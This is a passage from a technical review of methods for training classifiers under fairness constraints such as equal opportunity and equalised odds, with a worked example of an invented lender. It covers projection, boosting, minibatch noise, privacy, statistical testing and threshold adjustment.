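In the paper's image experiments, training with the layer worked better than adding the same projection to a finished network. One of the networks detected smiles with 91.8% accuracy when trained with the layer and 88.8% when the projection was added after training. Penalties strong enough to meet the constraint reduced accuracy to about 50%. These experiments equalised mean scores between demographic groups regardless of the true label, so the constraint was a surrogate for demographic parity. None of the paper's experiments enforces equalised odds.

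The paper gives a formula for equalised odds, which limits the difference between groups in mean prediction among positives and, separately, among negatives. The formula is linear, so projection is easy once the labels are known. They are known during training but not at prediction. A lender, for example, cannot shift the scores of the applicants who will repay without knowing who they are.

Using the layer only in training doesn't solve this. The layer would adjust positives and negatives by different amounts, so its output would contain information about the labels. The network would learn to rely on that information, which it won't have after training.

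One workaround replaces the unknown label with an estimate. An applicant with a 70% chance of repaying would count as 0.7 of a positive and 0.3 of a negative, and the constraint would stay linear. This works if the estimates are accurate within each group. But if the model underrates creditworthy applicants in group B, the people the constraint should help barely count as positives. Another option is to learn a fixed shift for each group from labelled data and apply it to everyone in that group, which amounts to adjusting each group's threshold after training.

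The layer does suit tasks where the outcome is already on record. In one of the paper's experiments, a model predicts the hourly wages of 1,200 employees to flag people who may be underpaid. The constraints compare predicted wages with actual wages, which the company knows.

The guarantee also depends on the batch. If every batch meets the tolerance ε, the gap over all batches together is at most

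ε + Δ × R × (1/p̄ + 1/(1 − p̄))

where p̄ is group A's overall share, Δ is the largest amount by which its share in any batch differs from p̄, and R is the largest group average in any batch, ignoring its sign. With equal groups, averages of up to 1 and shares that vary by 0.1, the extra term is 0.4, which would swamp a tolerance of 0.05. Giving every batch the same mix of groups removes the term. For equal opportunity, though, the mix that matters is the one among positives, and a lender can't arrange that without the labels.

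Small batches also hurt accuracy. A network that classified people as over 30 or not was 57.6% accurate with batches of 14 and 76.9% accurate with batches of 256. To address this, the paper uses a multiplier that carries over from one batch to the next, so that single batches can exceed the tolerance. The average gap per batch then falls to the tolerance in the long run, but under the proof's bound, halving the remaining excess can take 16 times as many batches. In either version, a person's score depends on who else is in the batch.

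### Projecting case weights in boosting

Boosting builds a classifier from many simple ones, such as decision trees with a single split. Each new tree trains with more weight on the cases that earlier trees got wrong. In *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) project these weights. For equal opportunity, their constraint limits the difference between the total weight on group A's positives and the total weight on group B's.

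At the start, each of the invented lender's 2,000 applicants has the same weight, so A's 500 positives make up 25% of the total weight and B's 200 make up 10%. With a limit of zero, the projection multiplies the weight of each positive by 0.63 in A and 1.58 in B, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Each group's positives then have about 16% of the total. The next tree trains on the projected weights, but its influence on the final classifier depends on its error under the original weights.

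Asiaee and Aryan stress that balanced weights do not guarantee balanced rates. The constraint depends on groups and labels but not on predictions, so it does not rule out any classifier. If both groups had 350 positives, the weights would be balanced from the start, however large the gap in TPR.

The projection can even work against the group with the lower TPR. Suppose the first tree misclassifies 20% of all cases and rejects 70 of A's 350 positives and 140 of B's 350. Standard boosting then gives each mistake four times the weight of a correct decision. If a correct decision has weight 1, A's positives have a total weight of 560 and B's have 770, so B would have more influence on the next tree. Balancing the totals cuts the weight of every positive in B by 15% and raises the weight of every positive in A by 17%.

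Asiaee and Aryan tested the method on three data sets, averaging over ten random splits:

| | Accuracy | Gap in TPR | Rounds of boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, standard boosting | 0.854 | 0.185 | 100 |
| Adult, limit 0.25 | 0.811 | 0.043 | 10 |
| Adult, limit 0.10 | 0.804 | 0.029 | 4.8 |
| German credit, standard boosting | 0.745 | 0.097 | 100 |
| German credit, limit 0.25 | 0.733 | 0.046 | 25.7 |
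| German credit, limit 0.10 | 0.735 | 0.063 | 17.4 |
| COMPAS, standard boosting | 0.669 | 0.188 | 100 |
| COMPAS, limit 0.25 | 0.669 | 0.188 | 100 |
| COMPAS, limit 0.10 | 0.660 | 0.169 | 17.3 |

The projection almost eliminates the gap on Adult but barely changes it on COMPAS. Asiaee and Aryan suggest that the groups in COMPAS are already more balanced, so the projection has little to correct. At a limit of 0.25, it had no effect there. The gap on COMPAS was as large as on Adult, which confirms that the rates can be unbalanced even when the weights are nearly balanced.

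The result on Adult is also hard to interpret because training ended early. Boosting stops when a new tree is wrong on at least half of the cases under the original weights, and with the limit at 0.10 this happened after about five rounds. A model made of five single-split trees may have a small gap because it finds few high earners of either sex. The standard model ran for 100 rounds, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of stopping early.

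Asiaee and Aryan also compared their method with the reductions approach of Agarwal and colleagues, which had no gap on Adult and an accuracy of 0.761. Predicting a low income for everyone gives almost exactly the same accuracy, so the reductions approach probably made the same prediction for everyone, and we can learn little about either method from the comparison.

The paper's main theorem bounds the training error in terms of each tree's edge, the amount by which its error rate falls below one half. The bound applies only if the edge under the projected weights is larger than a "fairness cost", which grows with the distance between the projected and original weights. On Adult with a limit of 0.25, the average edge was 0.133 and the average cost was 0.326, so the condition failed in the experiment meant to illustrate the theory. A developer who wants equal TPRs can at best use projected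 weights to generate candidate models, whose actual gaps still need to be measured.

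## Estimating the rates from minibatches and small groups

All of these methods require each group's error rates, which they usually estimate during training from a few dozen cases. A group's TPR depends only on its positives, so most of the cases in a minibatch don't affect the estimate.

### Why a fair model appears unfair

In the invented lender's data, a quarter of applicants are creditworthy members of group A and a tenth are creditworthy members of group B. A minibatch of 64 therefore contains, on average, 16 creditworthy applicants from A and about 6 from B. Roughly one batch in 850 has no creditworthy applicant from B, which leaves that group's TPR undefined.

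Suppose the model is already fair, with a TPR of 0.80 in both groups. It accepts each creditworthy applicant with probability 0.80, so the share it accepts out of n of them has a variance of 0.80 × 0.20/n. The variances of the two groups add up:

variance of the measured gap = 0.16/16 + 0.16/6.4 = 0.010 + 0.025 = 0.035

The standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.187. The measured gap is roughly normally distributed around zero, so its average absolute value is about √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times the standard deviation, or 0.15, even though the true gap is zero. Over two-thirds of the variance comes from group B's six applicants.

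A model with a true gap of 0.05 would show an average absolute gap of about 0.155, so a developer could not use a single batch to tell the two models apart.

### What the noise does to a penalty and to a multiplier

A penalty on the absolute gap pushes the model in a direction that depends on which group has the higher rate in the current batch. If the true gap is 0.05 in favour of group A, group B still has the higher rate in about 39% of batches, and the penalty then pushes the wrong way. The pushes mostly cancel, so the average push is about a fifth of what it would be on the full data.

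The noise also makes the penalty favour TPRs near 0 or 1, even when they don't reduce the true gap. Averaged over many batches, gradient descent lowers the expected measured gap, which a model can reduce by making the measurement less noisy. If both TPRs rose from 0.80 to 0.95, the average measured gap would fall from 0.15 to 0.08, while the true gap stayed at zero. The average measured gap also shrinks as both TPRs approach zero. Penalising only the excess over a tolerance of 0.05 helps little, because a fair model's measured gap exceeds that tolerance in 79% of batches.

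Noise affects multipliers less because their update uses the signed gap, whose errors average out. The errors don't cancel completely when a multiplier is at its floor of zero, because noise can push it up but not down. With a step size of 0.5, a tolerance of 0.05 and an update after every batch, each of the lender's two multipliers would hover around 0.13 for a fair model instead of staying at zero. Their effects cancel on average but still disturb the model between updates. A step size of 0.01 reduces each multiplier's average to about 0.003.

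With a step size of 0.5, a multiplier that uses the absolute gap would rise by about 0.05 per batch, even though the model is fair. If the model's TNR is 0.90 in both groups, the multiplier would be high enough after about 30 batches for training to favour rejecting everyone.

### Steadier estimates

The simplest remedy is to sample by group and label. The lender could draw 16 applicants from each of the four combinations, which rules out empty cells and lowers the average measured gap of a fair model to 0.11. The developer must then reweight the training loss, or the model will train on the batch's proportions instead of the population's. Creditworthy applicants in B make up 10% of the data but 25% of the batch, so each gets a weight of 0.4. Group B's other applicants get 1.6, and everyone in A keeps a weight of 1.

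Some data pipelines allow only random batches. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) divide by a group's known share of the data instead of its count in the batch, which keeps the estimate right on average even when a cell is empty. They count the positives that the model misses. For the lender, this gives an average measured gap of 0.17 for a fair model, whereas counting acceptances gives 0.33, because the number of acceptances varies more from batch to batch.

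The developer can next try a running average. Keeping 90% of the old estimate at each step and adding 10% of the new one reduces the average measured gap to about 0.03. The current batch still supplies the gradient, while the running average determines the direction and strength of the push. The drawback is that the average partly describes the model as it was ten or twenty steps earlier. Averaging helps a penalty more than a multiplier, because a multiplier already adds up past gaps.

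Using larger batches only for the constraint avoids the delay. Noise falls with the square root of the batch size, so a batch of 1,024 applicants gives a quarter of the noise of a batch of 64. Updating a multiplier requires scores but no gradients, so the larger batches add only modest computation. In the basic algorithm from *Differentially Private and Fair Deep Learning*, by Tran, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck, the model trains on minibatches, but the multipliers are updated once per epoch (a full pass through the training data), using all the data. The update uses the absolute gap, so it is essential to measure the gap on the full data.

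| How the lender estimates the gap | Average measured gap of a fair model |
|---|---|
| 64 applicants at random | 0.149 |
| 16 from each combination of group and label | 0.113 |
| 64 at random, running average that keeps 90% | 0.034 |
| 1,024 at random | 0.037 |

### Adapting the batches to the gap

Sampling can also enforce the constraint, without changes to the rest of the training code. *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) adjusts the make-up of the minibatches after each epoch, drawing more positives from the group whose positives the model misses more often.

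The lender's batches start with 25% creditworthy applicants from group A and 10% from group B. The other 65% are applicants who aren't creditworthy, and that share stays fixed. Because the model misses a larger share of B's creditworthy applicants, a step of 0.01 changes A's share of the batch to 24% and B's to 11%. These two shares keep shifting by 0.01 per epoch until B's TPR exceeds A's, and then they shift back.

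On average, this is the same as reweighting the loss. A share of 24% instead of 25% gives each creditworthy applicant in A a weight of 0.96, and a share of 11% instead of 10% gives each one in B a weight of 1.1. The log-sigmoid difference of Bendekgey and Sudderth produces exactly these weights at λ = 0.01. FairBatch acts like a multiplier that moves by a fixed amount in the direction of the gap. No weight can become negative, because no share can fall below zero.

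For equalised odds, a second number sets how the negatives are divided between the groups, and each update changes only the number whose gap is larger. Roh and colleagues prove that, for equal opportunity, the method gets within one step of the best division under conditions that convex losses nearly always meet. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks or to equalised odds.

The experiments tested equal opportunity between men and women with logistic regression, and each was repeated with ten random seeds. On COMPAS, the largest difference between a group's true positive rate and the overall rate fell from 0.239 to 0.022, while accuracy stayed at 68.1%. On Adult, the difference fell from 0.054 to 0.011, and accuracy fell from 84.5% to 84.4%. An older method that fixes the weights before training raised the difference on Adult to 0.134, which supports adjusting the weights in response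 to the model.

The results for neural networks are weaker. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned an image network, ResNet18, to predict age from faces, aiming for equalised odds across races. The largest deviation from the overall rates fell from 0.311 to 0.220 without a loss of accuracy, but the model was still very unequal. Discarding images until the groups were equal in size brought the deviation down to 0.139, but the network then classified only 47% of faces correctly.

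### Large networks and new data

Even a rate measured on the whole training set is an estimate. With the lender's 500 and 200 creditworthy applicants, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.033, so a model with no gap in the wider population would show an average absolute gap of 0.027 in samples of this size. Training makes the estimate less reliable because it selects a model whose gap is small on these particular people.

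A flexible model has more ways to do that. Veldanda and colleagues' large networks memorised the training labels, which left a penalty on error rates nothing to correct. One might hope to avoid this by applying the penalty to data held back from ordinary training. Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, tried both versions on chest X-rays, using a large pre-trained network that looks for five conditions. They compared men and women by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive above a random negative:

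| Average gap in AUC | Training images | Validation images (about 44,700) | Test images (234) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equalised-odds penalty on training images | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Equalised-odds penalty on validation images | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| Equal-loss penalty on training images | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that the network overfits the fairness penalty and that a penalty can make a model less fair on new data. The table supports only part of this. For the model whose penalty used training images, the validation images are also new data, and the gap on them was 0.007 with or without the penalty. The larger gaps on the test set come from only 234 images, so chance could explain much of the difference. The equalised-odds penalty clearly didn't help here, but the evidence that it made the model less fair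 is much weaker.

There are two further reasons for caution. AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so two groups can have the same AUC but different TPRs. The paper's formula also divides missed cases by the number of people in the group instead of the number of positives. For the invented lender, that would give 100/1,000 = 0.10 in group A and 80/1,000 = 0.08 in group B, so the penalty would favour A even though the model misses B's positives twice as often.

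Cherepanova and colleagues' face-recognition experiment is more convincing because its test set has 9,177 photographs of 1,000 people. To help women, they required a clearer separation between female faces during training. On new photographs of people from the training set, the gap in accuracy between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points, but on people the network had never seen, it rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points. The result shows how badly a fairness gain can carry over to new people, although the method was neither a penalty nor a multiplier.

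The equal-loss penalty was the one apparent success on the X-rays, but for the lung condition where it most narrowed the gap between the sexes, the differences between age groups grew. A developer should therefore also measure error rates for groups that the constraint leaves out.

### Separate data for the model and the multipliers

Cotter and colleagues use held-back data more sparingly. They split the training data in half, train the model on one half, and update the multipliers using the rates measured on the other.

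When a penalty is applied to held-back data, as in Cherepanova and colleagues' version, the network receives gradients from the held-back images, so all its parameters can adapt to them. In Cotter and colleagues' version, the second half of the data influences the model only through the multipliers, one per constraint, which are too few to memorise much.

They prove that, for two idealised versions of the method, the gap between the violation on the second half and the violation on new data has an upper bound that depends on the number of constraints and the size of the second half, but not on how complex the model is. This gives a reason to expect the method to help, but the bound is too loose to give a small lender a useful guarantee. For the invented lender, with 1,000 applicants in the second half, the bound is about 1.4, and no gap can exceed 1.

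The experiments used simpler versions without guarantees. One of them tested equal opportunity on COMPAS, with 4,110 people for training and 2,026 for testing. A positive here is someone who reoffends, and being flagged is the harm, so the constraint allowed the TPR of men, women, black people and white people to be at most 5% above the overall rate. Cotter and colleagues deliberately chose a neural network larger than the task needed and averaged the results over 100 random splits:

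| | Test error | Largest violation on test data |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 35.3% | 0.046 |
| Same data for model and multipliers | 35.3% | 0.038 |
| Separate halves | 37.8% | 0.004 |

The ordinary constraint had almost no effect because the unconstrained network exceeded the limit by only 0.004 on the training data, which left the multipliers little to correct. Training the network on one half of the data and the multipliers on the other revealed the real violation and nearly removed it.

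Using separate halves of the data raised the error by 2.5 percentage points. Some of this increase comes from training the network on half as much data, but the experiment has no unconstrained network trained on half the data, so how much is unknown. On a private Google data set for matching business listings, where the constraints included recall in 16 countries, using separate halves made no difference to the violation.

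The method also works only if changing the multipliers can still change the model. If a very large network classifies every case in the first half correctly and by a wide margin, a hinge surrogate has zero gradient on those cases, so raising the multipliers has no effect. The networks in these tests had a single layer of 50 hidden units, so they provide no evidence about networks of the size that Cherepanova and colleagues used.

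### Tightening the constraint to allow for sampling error

Using separate data can remove the average violation and still leave the lender over the limit half the time. Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2022), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, prove that an ordinary constraint has this failure rate in large samples. If meeting the constraint lowers accuracy, training stops with a measured gap of exactly 0.05, the most allowed. Sampling error is as likely to make the measured gap too small as too large, so the true gap exceeds 0.05 about half the time.

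The remedy is a safety margin:

measured gap + z × standard error ≤ δ

Here z depends on how sure the lender wants to be, and is 1.64 for 95%. The lender's standard error is 0.033, so the margin is 0.055, which is larger than the tolerance of 0.05. The constraint then can't be met in both directions, because A's TPR would have to be below B's and B's below A's. With 200 creditworthy applicants in group B, the lender can't promise a tolerance of 0.05 with 95% confidence. With five times as many applicants, the margin would shrink to 0.025, and the lender would have to train for a measured gap of at most 0.025.

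This margin makes the constraint awkward to optimise, so Xue and colleagues use an almost equivalent condition, which requires the constraint to hold on every slightly reweighted version of the training data. The chosen confidence determines how far the weights may move. Multipliers can enforce this condition with moderate extra computation. When there are several constraints, Xue and colleagues first train without margins to see which ones bind, then tighten only those. The chance of meeting all the constraints still falls as their number grows. For example, two independent constraints that each hold with 95% confidence both hold only about 90% of the time.

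In their main experiment, they treated the Adult data as the whole population, drew 100 samples, each half its size, and trained logistic regression on each under demographic parity. The ordinary constraint held in about half the runs. The tightened versions held about as often as intended, in 60% to 95% of runs, and the strictest raised the error rate by about two percentage points.

They also compared true positive rates between people with and without a graduate degree, using data on credit-card defaults. The tightened constraint again held with high probability, but the ordinary constraint and Cotter and colleagues' method of splitting the data in half did not achieve this. This is consistent with the COMPAS result, because the average violation can be near zero even when half the runs exceed the limit.

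The theory assumes large samples and a single best solution, and a neural network doesn't have a single best solution. A lender with a simple model and a firm limit should tighten the constraint. If the model is flexible enough to memorise its training data, the gap measured on that data is misleading, and a margin based on sampling error alone will be too small.

### When group membership is a guess

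Many lenders don't know their applicants' race. American agencies and companies commonly estimate it from surname and address, which gives a probability that each person belongs to a given group. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*, study what a developer can guarantee with these estimates and a small set of people whose group is known.

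Suppose 100 creditworthy applicants live in a neighbourhood where each has an 80% chance of belonging to group B, and the lender refuses 40 of them. Another 100 live where the chance is 20%, and the lender refuses 20. There are two natural ways to estimate the gap in refusal rates:

- Count each person partly in each group, according to the probabilities. The refusal rates are then 0.36 in B and 0.24 in A, a gap of 0.12.
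- Fit a straight line of refusals against the probability of belonging to B. Refusals rise by 0.20 as the probability rises by 0.60, which implies a gap of 0.33 between a probability of 0 and a probability of 1.

Weighting by probability gives the correct gap if refusals depend only on the neighbourhood, and the straight line gives it if they depend only on the group. Elzayn and colleagues prove that the true gap lies between the two estimates if members of B are refused more often than members of A with the same estimated probability, and if refusals within each group rise with that probability.

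Their training method constrains the straight-line estimate on the full data to stay within a limit and enforces the two conditions on the small labelled set, so the true gap must also be within that limit. The developer then trains a second model with all the signs reversed, to cover a gap in the other direction, and keeps the more accurate of the two.

Requiring the conditions excludes models that are fair but violate one of them. The guarantee also depends on the probabilities being accurate for the people the criterion covers. For equal opportunity, these are creditworthy applicants, and a surname-based estimate for the general population may be wrong for them. The labelled set must also be large enough to check the conditions reliably, so small samples remain a problem.

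Elzayn and colleagues tested the method mainly on voter registration data. Its bounds on the true gap were up to 5.5 times tighter than those of earlier methods, which used no labelled set, and classifiers trained under the same limit lost up to five percentage points less accuracy. These are best cases, but they are a strong reason to collect at least some true group labels, for example through a voluntary survey.

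### When group membership must stay private

Kilbertus and colleagues used encryption to hide people's groups during training, but a finished model can still reveal something about the people it learned from. Differential privacy limits this by requiring that adding or changing one person's record make any training result at most e^ε times as likely (about 2.7 times for ε = 1), apart from a small probability of failure. Developers usually achieve this by clipping each person's gradient to a maximum length and adding random noise to the sum of the gradients.

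Rate constraints complicate private training because one applicant's effect on a group's true positive rate depends on how many other positives from that group are in the batch. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (Yaghini, Menart and colleagues, 2025) solves this by adding noise to a table of the model's predictions for each group, or for each group and label under equalised odds. The same noisy table is used to update both the model and the multipliers, so the multipliers need no extra noise.

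Privacy noise distorts the rates of small groups most. With ε = 1 for a single step, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 1.4. In the lender's minibatch of 64, group B has about 6 positives, so this noise alone moves its TPR by about 0.22, more than the sampling error of 0.16. Training takes many steps that share one privacy budget, although randomly sampling the batches lets the budget cover more steps. Private training therefore needs much larger batches. In Yaghini and colleagues' convergence theorem, the error depends on the size of the smallest cell, and halving the error can require 16 times as many people in that cell.

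In practice, the loss of accuracy from private training varied with the size of the model. For logistic regression on data sets such as Adult, Yaghini and colleagues nearly matched the accuracy of training without privacy. An image network with 6.4 million parameters reached 90% accuracy at ε = 1 with a gap of 0.10 in acceptance rates, compared with 95% for a network trained without privacy. That experiment used demographic parity, and the loss could well be larger under equalised odds, which divides the data into smaller cells. Yaghini and colleagues tested equalised odds with logistic regression on credit-card data, where their method was more accurate than earlier private methods at the same gap.

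Clipping can also prevent a model from meeting its constraint, because it limits how much a multiplier can affect each update. In a test on Adult without noise, Yaghini and colleagues required a false negative rate of zero, and training missed this target whenever they clipped gradients to a length below 12.5. When they loosened the constraint, training could meet it with tighter clipping.

Tran and colleagues protect only the group label, which requires less noise because the ordinary training loss doesn't use it. The noise they add to the model's update is inversely proportional to one less than the size of the smallest group in the batch. For the lender's positives, the divisor is about 5 with batches of 64 and about 101 with batches of 1,024. But the protection is weaker because, as Yaghini and colleagues point out, an attacker may still identify people from their other features, or infer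 the group from features that correlate with it.

Privacy also rules out exact equality. Tran and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Rachel Cummings and co-authors that a classifier cannot be more accurate than a constant prediction if it satisfies both exact equal opportunity and the strictest form of differential privacy, which allows no probability of failure. Under that form of privacy, any model that training could produce from one data set must be possible from every other. The model would therefore need equal TPRs on all of them, and only a useless model has that property. A lender that promises this form of privacy has to set a tolerance above zero for the difference in TPRs.

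## Testing whether the trained model meets the requirement, and at what cost

A gap in error rates between groups that looks small at the end of training may be larger on new applicants, because a surrogate can approximate the rates poorly and a flexible model can overfit the constraint. The developer therefore has to measure the finished model's error rates on fresh data and check whether a simpler method would have closed the gap with less loss of accuracy.

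### Measuring the rates on untouched data

Before training, the developer sets aside a validation set for choosing settings such as the penalty weight, and a test set for measuring the final model. If a developer trains 20 models and keeps the one with the smallest gap on the test set, that gap is small partly by chance. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) avoids this by using 30% of the data to train a network, 35% to set the cut-offs and 35% to test, and it averages the results over 50 random seeds.

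On the test set, the developer counts actual decisions at the cut-off the model will use, and ignores the surrogate. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a rate measured on n people is

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ n)

For a gap, square the margins of the two rates, add them and take the square root. If the invented lender's 2,000 applicants are a test set, the results are:

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
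|---|---|---|
| TPR, group A | 0.80 | 0.765 to 0.835 |
| TPR, group B | 0.60 | 0.532 to 0.668 |
| Gap in TPR | 0.20 | 0.124 to 0.276 |
| TNR, group A | 0.90 | 0.874 to 0.926 |
| TNR, group B | 0.95 | 0.935 to 0.965 |
| Gap in TNR | 0.05 | 0.020 to 0.080 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the model clearly fails on the TPR. The test is inconclusive on the TNR, because the interval includes values both within and outside the tolerance. A model is shown to pass only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. If the lender had tested on only 400 applicants, the interval for the TPR gap would run from 0.03 to 0.37.

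Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, worked out how many people guarantee a reliable test. Their test separates models with no gap from models with a gap of at least α, by raising an alarm when the measured gap exceeds α/2. It gives the right answer with probability above 1 − δ if the number of people tested exceeds

16 × ln(32/δ) ÷ (α² × the share of people in the smallest combination of group and label)

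The lender's smallest combination of group and outcome is creditworthy applicants in group B, who make up 10% of all applicants. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee therefore requires about 414,000 applicants. It is very cautious because it covers every possible model. Under the normal approximation used for the table, about 14,000 should be enough, which is still more than many lenders have.

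A test should not require exactly equal rates. Woodworth and colleagues give the example of a sample with two positives in one group and three in the other. The first group's TPR can only be 0, 1/2 or 1 and the second's only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the two are equal only if the model accepts all the positives or none.

With more than two groups, the measure is often the largest gap between any two of them, and there is no simple formula for its confidence interval. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, use the bootstrap instead. They draw many samples from the test set with replacement, recompute the measure on each, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

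The developer should report both true and false positive rates, even if the constraint covers only one. In a benchmark by Han and colleagues, a model used census data to predict whether people had a job. Its acceptance rates for men and women differed by 0.6 percentage points and its true positive rates by 0.9, but its false positive rates differed by about 10 points. A developer who had checked only demographic parity and equal opportunity would have missed the gap in false positive rates.

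### Constant predictions and lucky runs

A model that accepts or rejects nearly everyone also has small gaps between groups. A quick check is TPR + TNR − 1 for each group, which is 0 for constant or random predictions and 1 for a perfect model. The invented lender's model scores 0.70 in group A and 0.55 in group B, so it is far from constant. Comparing the model's accuracy with that of the best constant prediction also helps.

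Retraining the same model with a different random seed and data split can change the gap considerably. Han and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times. On the Adult income data, accuracy was 85.4% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while the TPR gap between men and women was 7.9 points with a standard deviation of 2.9. On the German credit data, which cover only 1,000 people, the equalised-odds gap between the sexes was 14.5 points with a standard deviation of 11.6, so a single run on such data provides almost no evidence for a method.

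The average over seeds shows how well a method works, but the lender will deploy a single model. The developer should therefore also report how many runs exceeded the tolerance and test the chosen model separately.

Comparisons between methods need the same data preparation and the same tolerance. Han and colleagues found that the accuracy reported for Adult differed by as much as 17 percentage points between papers, which they attribute to differences in preprocessing and data splits. If one method leaves a gap of 0.04 and another closes it completely, the first will often be more accurate because it reduced the gap less. For a fair comparison, one can plot accuracy against the gap for each method and compare accuracies at the same gap.

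### Who gained and who lost

A zero gap looks the same whether the lender raised the lower TPR or cut the higher one:

| | TPR, group A | TPR, group B | Gap | Creditworthy applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 520 |
| Group B raised | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 560 |
| Group A lowered | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 420 |

The third model refuses 100 more creditworthy people than the original and helps nobody. To detect this, the developer can split the improvement into two parts:

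reduction in the gap = fall in group A's TPR + rise in group B's TPR

In Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's adversarial training experiment, the fall in men's true positive rate (TPR) accounts for about 96% of the reduction in the TPR gap between men and women. A developer who finds a similar result should try setting a minimum TPR for each group before accepting the model.

### A benchmark on census data

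Kliachkin and colleagues compared several constrained optimisers on one small network. They used ACSIncome, a data set from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Their sample covered 17,917 people in Oklahoma, described by nine features. The protected groups were white people, 30.8% of whom were high earners, and non-white people, 20.7% of whom were. They removed race from the model's inputs and used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

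The network had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The constraint required the average logistic loss in the two groups to differ by at most 0.005. They chose each method's settings on the validation data and ran it ten times:

- ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with no constraint
- the same with a penalty on differences in accuracy, from the *fairret* library
- an augmented Lagrangian, which combines a multiplier with a squared penalty
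- a smoothed augmented Lagrangian, which also pulls the parameters towards a running average of their earlier values
- the switching subgradient method, which lowers the training loss while the measured violation is small enough and otherwise takes a step to reduce the violation
- Stochastic Ghost, which treats the constraint as linear at each step

The test results below are averages over the ten runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. Lower is better throughout.

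| | Equalised-odds measure | Error rate | Demographic-parity measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.155 ± 0.015 | 0.209 ± 0.019 | 0.098 |
| Penalty | 0.141 ± 0.028 | 0.211 ± 0.019 | 0.091 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.114 ± 0.014 | 0.244 ± 0.007 | 0.058 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.108 ± 0.018 | 0.223 ± 0.013 | 0.083 |
| Switching subgradient | 0.168 ± 0.036 | 0.212 ± 0.020 | 0.103 |
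| Stochastic Ghost | 0.123 ± 0.059 | 0.239 ± 0.020 | 0.086 |

The smoothed augmented Lagrangian did best. It cut the equalised-odds measure by 30%, from 0.155 to 0.108, while the error rate rose from 0.209 to 0.223. The plain augmented Lagrangian achieved a similar reduction with more errors. Its precision was nearly equal between the groups in training but much less equal on the test data. Stochastic Ghost's results varied so much between runs that their average means little.

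None of these models made constant predictions. If three-quarters of the sample is white, roughly the share in Oklahoma, predicting a low income for everyone gives an error rate of about 0.28. The smoothed method lost about a fifth of the unconstrained network's advantage over that baseline, and the plain augmented Lagrangian lost nearly half.

The fall in the equalised-odds measure is large compared with the spread between runs. But the test set had only 1,792 people, perhaps 90 of them non-white high earners, so the TPR of that group is uncertain by about ±0.10. If all ten runs used the same test set, averaging them does not reduce this uncertainty.

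The measure's scale is also unclear. The published formula averages each group's distance from the mean of the groups. With two groups, that distance is half the gap between them, so a value of 0.155 would mean that the gaps in TPR and TNR average 0.31. Han and colleagues found far smaller gaps between racial groups on a larger ACSIncome sample, so the table's values may instead be averages of the two gaps without the halving. The 30% reduction is the same on either scale.

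The benchmark constrained the groups' overall losses, not their TPRs or TNRs. Overall losses combine positives and negatives, so they can hide a gap in TPR, just as overall accuracy can. The switching subgradient method satisfied the loss constraint best, but its equalised-odds measure was slightly worse than without the constraint. The benchmark is therefore useful evidence about which optimisers are stable, but only indirect evidence about training under equalised odds.

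A second experiment used data on people in Virginia. The protected groups were five categories of marital status, and each group's loss could differ from the average loss by at most 0.05. Without a constraint, the network exceeded this limit for widowed, divorced and never-married people. With a penalty, it met the limit on the training data but eventually exceeded it for divorced people on the test data. The three constrained methods stayed within the limit.

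Kliachkin and colleagues conclude that the penalty is harder to tune. On the validation data, a weight of 0.3 left a violation of 0.030 with a loss of 0.475, a weight of 0.4 left 0.001 with a loss of 0.512, and a weight of 0.5 left none with a loss of 0.550. The smoothed augmented Lagrangian had almost no violation at any of four combinations of step sizes, with losses between 0.530 and 0.542. It was less sensitive to its settings, but the best penalty weight, 0.4, gave a lower loss than any of the four. The main benefit of using multipliers was avoiding the search for the right weight.

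### Adjusting the thresholds after training

All of these methods change how the model learns. Hardt and colleagues proposed leaving the trained model alone and choosing a separate cut-off for each group. This needs only the score, group and true label of each person in a sample, so it works even if the developer cannot retrain the model.

The developer first calculates each group's TPR and false positive rate at every cut-off. Plotting the first rate against the second gives the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A higher curve means the score separates positives from negatives better.

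For equal opportunity, the developer picks a target true positive rate, finds the cut-off that achieves it in each group, and adds up the loss from the resulting errors. The total loss is a convex function of the target, so a search that repeatedly discards a third of the remaining range quickly finds the target with the lowest loss. If the scores are fine-grained, each group needs only one fixed cut-off, with no randomisation.

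For equalised odds, the developer needs a point that both groups can reach, but their ROC curves may not cross anywhere useful. The lottery between two cut-offs described earlier lets each group reach the whole region under its curve. The developer then picks the point with the lowest expected loss among those that lie in both regions. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) proves that, under mild assumptions, such a point exists for any model that predicts better than chance, and that the point is also better than chance.

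The invented lender can do this even with nothing but its model's yes-or-no decisions. The cheapest common point has a TPR of 0.611 and a false positive rate of 0.076. To reach it, the lender

- refuses a random 23.6% of the applicants in group A whom the model accepts, about 106 people, of whom 94 would repay
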